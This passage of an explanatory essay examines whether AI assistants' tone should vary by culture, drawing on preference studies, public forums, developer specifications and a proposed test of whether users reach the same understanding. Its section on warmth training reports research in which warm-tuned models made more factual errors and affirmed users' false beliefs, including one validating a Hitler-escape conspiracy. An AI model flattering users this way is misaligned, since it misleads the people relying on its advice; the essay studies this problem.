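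National averages can also hide the preferences of larger groups. Suppose 60 per cent of people in a country have group 2's tastes and 40 per cent have group 1's. The blunt reply then averages 3.84 and the cushioned one 3.36, a gap that looks decisive even though 40 per cent of people prefer the cushioned reply.

Simulated raters cannot yet fill gaps in the human data. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's background and stated preferences. After reading the person's conversations, it picked their favourite model 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Yet the combined simulated rankings reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly. A developer who checked only the overall result would not notice how poorly the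 simulation represented individuals.

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In an early example, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), people used an online platform to propose and vote on principles, and researchers trained a model to follow them. Recent exercises have included more countries, but tone has mostly been a side issue.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of up to 20 prompts. About a third of them lived in the United States. Everyone had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language. As in Community Alignment, the replies were deliberately varied, and three of the four represented different opinions about how best to answer. The prompts covered subjective parts of OpenAI's Model Spec, including its instruction to be empathetic.

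On average, participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a model that ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Agreement was lowest on political, sexual and conspiracy-related content. OpenAI based its changes on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, which it said could lead to several defaults instead of one. Those disagreements may be the most useful part of the data for studying tone.

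OpenAI later published some of them. In Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues' *CoVal* (2026), the same participants rated criteria for a good reply from -10 to 10 and could add their own. The dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many concern tone. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favoured a reply that states "a clear moral objection", but also one with a neutral tone that doesn't scold.

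*CoVal* has a full version, which keeps both of these criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For this prompt, the core version includes neither of the two. A developer who used only the core version would learn that the reply should challenge the stereotype, but not that people wanted different tones. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

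The scoring rule for the full version can hide disagreement too. Each criterion's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people give an average of 4 therefore has the same weight as one that a single person wrote and rated 8. Suppose half the raters give "open with sympathy" a 10 and the other half give it -10. Its average is zero, so it has no effect on the score, just like a criterion that nobody cares about. Reporting the spread of ratings alongside the average would distinguish these two cases.

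The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, from a civil society group called the Collective Intelligence Project, draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that in one round 36.5 per cent of respondents said they would find statements of empathy convincing evidence that an AI was conscious, compared with 54.3 per cent for signs of learning and adaptation. These answers concern what people believe about AI more than how they want it to talk. But the project also uses its data to test how well models predict the answers of particular groups, and the same method would work for questions about tone.

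In public forums run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants read balanced briefing material, question experts and talk in small groups before they answer. One forum with Meta, described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should interact with people. In another, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how humanlike AI agents should be, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

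A forum in November 2025 came closer to asking whether an assistant's manner should vary by culture. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in the United States and India favoured agents tailored to their culture over standardised ones. They wanted users to state their preferences rather than have agents infer them from location or language. They were judging a general principle, so the result doesn't show which tone they would choose or whether they would change a setting to get it.

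Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had a similar view after trying personalised models. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 74 to methods that rely on what users say or how they rate replies, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Their stated preferences were also fairly stable. When they saw the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that these still described what they wanted, although nearly half made small edits.

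## Which parts of an assistant's character should vary by culture

A developer can't rely on preferences alone to decide how far an assistant should adapt to a culture. Even if most people in a country prefer gentle criticism, the developer may have good reasons not to soften it past a certain point. The three main positions are to give everyone the same character, follow local norms, or let each user choose.

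### One character, local characters or a choice

The main argument for giving an assistant the same character in every culture is fairness. If it is frank in one language and soothing in another, some users get better warnings than others. A single character is also easier to test, and people who use several languages know what to expect. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) describes a universalist version of this view, in which giving everyone the same guidance ensures that all users can get advice based on equality and individual autonomy.

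The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this position in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, though he wasn't discussing culture. When OpenAI removed style guidance from its Model Spec in October 2026, it cut back passages on kindness and loving humanity, and he objected that these are not matters of style. Anyone who agrees with him is unlikely to want an assistant's kindness to vary by market.

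Supporters of adaptation can reply that the same behaviour has different effects in different places. Slang and emoji seem to have lowered trust in a chatbot in Japan but not in Brazil, and an assistant that takes a ritual Persian offer literally misunderstands it. Pourdavood describes a pluralist view that people may need advice that considers their social circumstances without endorsing harmful practices. The Americans and Indians in Meta's 2025 forum also preferred agents tailored to their culture.

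The third position is that users know their own tastes better than a developer who guesses from their country. OpenAI leans this way, and stressed its commitment to customisation in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, that style should follow users' preferences more closely under the October 2026 version. But the developer still has to pick a default for people who never change a setting, and someone who asks for gentle feedback may not realise that it could leave out something they need to know.

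### The same criticism for two users

Suppose two people, one writing in Hindi and one in Russian, give an assistant the same plan for a coffee subscription business funded by a bank loan. The Russian speaker gets a blunt reply ("you run out of money in month seven"), while the Hindi speaker gets a softer one ("money might get tight around month seven"). This exaggerates a difference Anthropic found between Claude's replies in the two languages.

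If both users realise that they shouldn't borrow before running a trial, only the tone has differed. But if the Hindi speaker concludes that the plan is basically sound and takes out the loan, the softer wording has changed the message. This suggests testing any local variation in tone by whether two users in the same circumstances come away with the same understanding.

Two users should come away from a warning with the same understanding only if their circumstances are the same. If one would lose their home if a business failed and the other only their savings, the first should get a stronger warning. Their shared understanding must also match the assistant's actual assessment, since both could be misled in the same way. Users don't have to agree with the assistant, and if they understand the warning and borrow anyway, that is their own decision.

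Using the same wording everywhere can fail the test, just as careless adaptation can. An assistant that calls the loan "quite risky" everywhere probably gives British users a weaker warning than American ones. Keeping the assistant's character the same across cultures may therefore require different wording.

The test also leaves a lot of room for adaptation. Greetings, honorifics, emoji, apologies and praise for effort can vary, as long as readers still get the point. Across cultures, the reply should be consistent in whether it mentions the main problem, how serious it makes the problem seem and what it recommends. Hedges need the most care, because they can be both a courtesy and a statement about how likely something is.

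A good way to pass is to put the cushioning around the message and not inside it:

> You've clearly put a lot of work into this, and I can see why the idea appeals to you. But as it stands, if 10 per cent subscribe, you would run out of money in month seven. I'd suggest running a paid trial before you borrow.

This is much warmer than the blunt reply but states the danger just as plainly. In Brown and Levinson's terms, it is positive politeness. Some readers will want more hedging, and for them a comfortable tone may conflict with a clear warning.

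### Measuring what readers conclude

Ratings of warmth or politeness cannot show whether a reply passes. An experiment would have to ask people what they took it to mean. Researchers could choose several business plans with known faults, decide what the assistant should conclude about each, and have native speakers in two countries write a blunt and a cushioned version of the feedback. Participants would imagine that the plan was theirs, read one version at random and answer three questions:

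1. What does the reply recommend: borrowing now, running a trial first or giving up?
2. What is the most serious problem it mentions?
3. What would you do?

The first two questions measure understanding. The third also depends on trust and willingness to take risks, so the answers could differ between countries even if everyone understood the reply. None of the questions uses a rating scale, which avoids habits such as choosing the midpoint. Suppose the following percentages of respondents correctly answer "running a trial first".

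| Reply | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 92 | 90 |
| Cushioned | 88 | 61 |

With these invented results, a developer could use either reply in country A. In country B, 39 per cent of readers would misunderstand the cushioned reply, even if they liked it better. If A preferred the blunt reply and B the cushioned one, giving each country its favourite would fail the test, because 92 per cent of readers would understand the advice in A but only 61 per cent in B. The developer could then try a version for country B with the cushioning around the message.

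The researchers should decide in advance how large a gap they would accept. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the gap is small enough, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. With 50 readers in each country, even a gap between 92 and 82 per cent would not be significant. If about 90 per cent of readers understand the advice in both countries, the study needs around 620 readers in each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is under 5 percentage points.

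### What training for warmth does to accuracy

The same-understanding test is easiest to pass if a developer can change an assistant's tone without affecting its advice, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that this is harder than it sounds.

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to make every reply warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same, and compared a random 50 rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small. They measured warmth by comparing how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

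The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling or a mistaken belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

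| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

An increase of 5 to 12 points is a better guide to the typical effect than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, since the averages are mostly lower.

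The warm models were also about 40 per cent more likely to affirm a user's false belief. This is a relative increase, so a model that used to agree 20 times in 100 would now agree 28 times. The warm models' error rate was already about 7 percentage points higher when users stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points in the table seem to come from extra agreement.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives one example. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together". It wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

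Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average against 877), but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7.0 points higher.

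In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the conditions. Fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain the warm models' additional errors. But the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, and the experiment cannot show which feature of the warm replies was responsible.

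Warmth may not always reduce accuracy. The researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Commercial developers may already use more sophisticated methods than the experiment's fine-tuning, and the models it tested are now old.

### Raising warmth in some languages only

Suppose a developer finds that Hindi speakers prefer warm replies and Dutch speakers prefer blunt ones, and trains the assistant accordingly. If the results carried over, Hindi speakers would get about 7 more wrong answers per 100 factual questions, while Dutch speakers would get few or no more.

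This could do most harm in cases like the coffee business. Its owner believes, without evidence, that 40 per cent of trial customers will subscribe, and may well be emotional about the plan. Warm models showed some of their largest increases in errors when users expressed feelings along with false beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not compare cultures or languages, so the size of any such gap is unknown. It could depend on how people write as well as on the model. Warmth had a larger effect when users were sad and a smaller one when they were deferential, so a country where people often mention their feelings to an assistant might be worse off than one where people address it respectfully.

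The kind of warmth may also matter. The training combined empathy, inclusive pronouns, informality and validation. A respectful Hindi pronoun involves none of these, and there is no obvious reason it would make an assistant worse at medicine. Validation is more likely to do so, because telling users that their view makes sense is close to telling them it is right. A careful developer could adapt forms of address first, and adapt validation only after tests show that it is safe.

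Those tests would have to use the local language and include users who express feelings and mistaken beliefs. The standard tests mostly did not detect the problem, even in the fine-tuned models. Instructing a model to be warm takes fewer resources than training it for a country, and had smaller and less consistent effects. Even so, it lowered one model's accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

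### Objections to adaptation

Even accurate adaptation can offend people if it relies on stereotypes. The ratings in D3CODE showed that a country's average is a poor guide to any one person, and names are probably worse. A German whose grandparents came from Turkey may have a Turkish name and thoroughly German expectations of an adviser, and could reasonably resent an assistant that treats them as a foreigner. Language is a safer cue, because a reply in Japanese has to use some level of politeness anyway, but speakers of the same language also have very different expectations.

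People within a country can also disagree about its norms. Suppose younger employees want to drop honorifics at work while their managers insist on them. An assistant that always drafts emails with honorifics favors the managers, and if enough people use it, it could slow a change that was already happening. Relying on surveys makes this worse because they go out of date. For example, the data Pourdavood used to compare Claude with 90 countries date from 2017 to 2022.

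A uniform assistant has this problem too. Pourdavood worries that people who write with a model based on one tradition will produce work within its limits, and that later models will learn from that work. Any default used by millions of people is likely to influence how they communicate. Letting users change the tone helps in both cases, because those who reject the default don't have to keep it.

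The most serious objection is that copying local habits of deference could leave some users less well informed. In many places, people soften criticism for someone senior, or expect women to be more accommodating than men. An assistant that copied these habits might tell a company director that a plan "could benefit from some adjustments" but tell a junior employee that it would fail. The director would have a more pleasant conversation but learn less about the plan's flaws. Similarly, a woman could lose her savings if an assistant followed a custom of protecting women from blunt talk about money.

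This worry has some basis, as GPT-4o's answers in the taarof study sometimes relied on the idea that men should pay for dinner. The same-understanding test can detect the problem if researchers compare men with women and senior with junior people within each country, but comparing national averages would miss it. The test would not detect condescension, because a patronising reply can still be clear.

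### Whose character is the default?

The main objection to uniformity is that a supposedly neutral default reflects a particular culture. Pourdavood tested this with 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs about topics like religion, family and politics. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 each question five times and compared its answers with national averages. The answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States, where Anthropic is based, came 14th at 0.77, and Libya was last at 0.28.

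On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answers were outside the range of all 90 countries. For example, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it answered 10 out of 10, while the national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds.

That description makes Claude sound stranger than it is. A country can only average 10 if every respondent answers 10, so a Dane who chose 10 would also be outside the range of all 90 countries. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scale may exaggerate the result. Comparing Claude with individual respondents would show how unusual its whole set of answers is. Pourdavood also chose questions on which countries disagree most, so the results don't describe Claude's advice in general.

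He then turned the questions into requests for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. Some requests opened with "I'm writing to you from", followed by the name of one of 12 countries. Naming a country hardly changed the values in the advice. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country had a significant overall effect. The coded position changed in a quarter of cases, and 60 per cent of those changes were towards the country's own average.

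The paper's abstract says that Claude adapted its framing to the country but not its values, but the results give little support to the claim about framing. The mix of approaches, such as giving clear directions or presenting several views with a lean towards one, was largely the same for every country and varied much more by topic. About 80 per cent of the replies about gender and family gave clear directions, compared with 9 per cent of those about economic values. A separate copy of the same Claude model classified the advice, though a human coder agreed with it on 39 of 40 sampled replies.

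Despite its title, the study is weaker evidence about Claude's constitution. It tested two models from 2025, before Anthropic published the January 2026 constitution, and did not compare them with a model trained without one. Pourdavood accepts that the models' values could come from the training text or from human feedback. The study also measured moral views, not tone, and a model with northern European opinions about divorce can express them warmly or coldly.

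It still undermines the idea that a developer can avoid the question of culture by treating everyone alike. The same-understanding test cannot settle disagreements about values, because it starts from an assessment the assistant has already made. That assessment is mostly arithmetic for the coffee business, but for the father it depends partly on what he and his family value and partly on facts such as whether his son could be arrested. Advice that ignored the law in his country would be bad even by universalist standards.

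### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. The table compares the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution with the Model Spec of 29 October 2026.

| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A core value | "Care" is one of five core values |
| Candour | Honesty is a core value | Honesty and transparency together are a core value |
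| Tone | Left largely to judgement in context | Users' preferences count for more, with most detailed style rules gone |
| Local norms | No rule for how values should vary by language | Models should follow relevant social and professional norms |

The constitution is closest to the first position. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", which describes one character for everyone. But Anthropic found that Claude's values vary between languages in ways the company did not deliberately choose. It says that deciding how they should vary would mean weighing the views of people who speak those languages.

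OpenAI combines all three positions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version makes following relevant social norms a default and includes a section on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. Deciding which norms are relevant is difficult. When someone in Mumbai writes to ChatGPT in English about a dispute with a German supplier, at least three sets of norms could apply.

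In a part of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. An assistant that hides bad news because people from a certain country supposedly can't take it would be doing that. OpenAI also wants the model to point out consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. This is close to what the same-understanding test requires for the coffee business.

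An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from October of that year, set a clearer limit on adaptation. The company committed never to let customisation, personalisation or localisation override any principle above the level of a "guideline" in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, except to comply with the law. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule, and context alone can override them. Such a limit therefore protects a frank warning better if the developer treats candour as something stronger than a guideline.

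According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI also updated its guidance in August to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the assumption that 40 per cent of trial customers will subscribe.

These documents describe aims, and KIberblick notes OpenAI's own statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Product decisions can also make tone vary for reasons unrelated to culture. On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that the change applied to Free, Go and signed-out users, while the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. If the share of people who pay for Plus or Pro differs between countries, ChatGPT's average tone now differs between them too.
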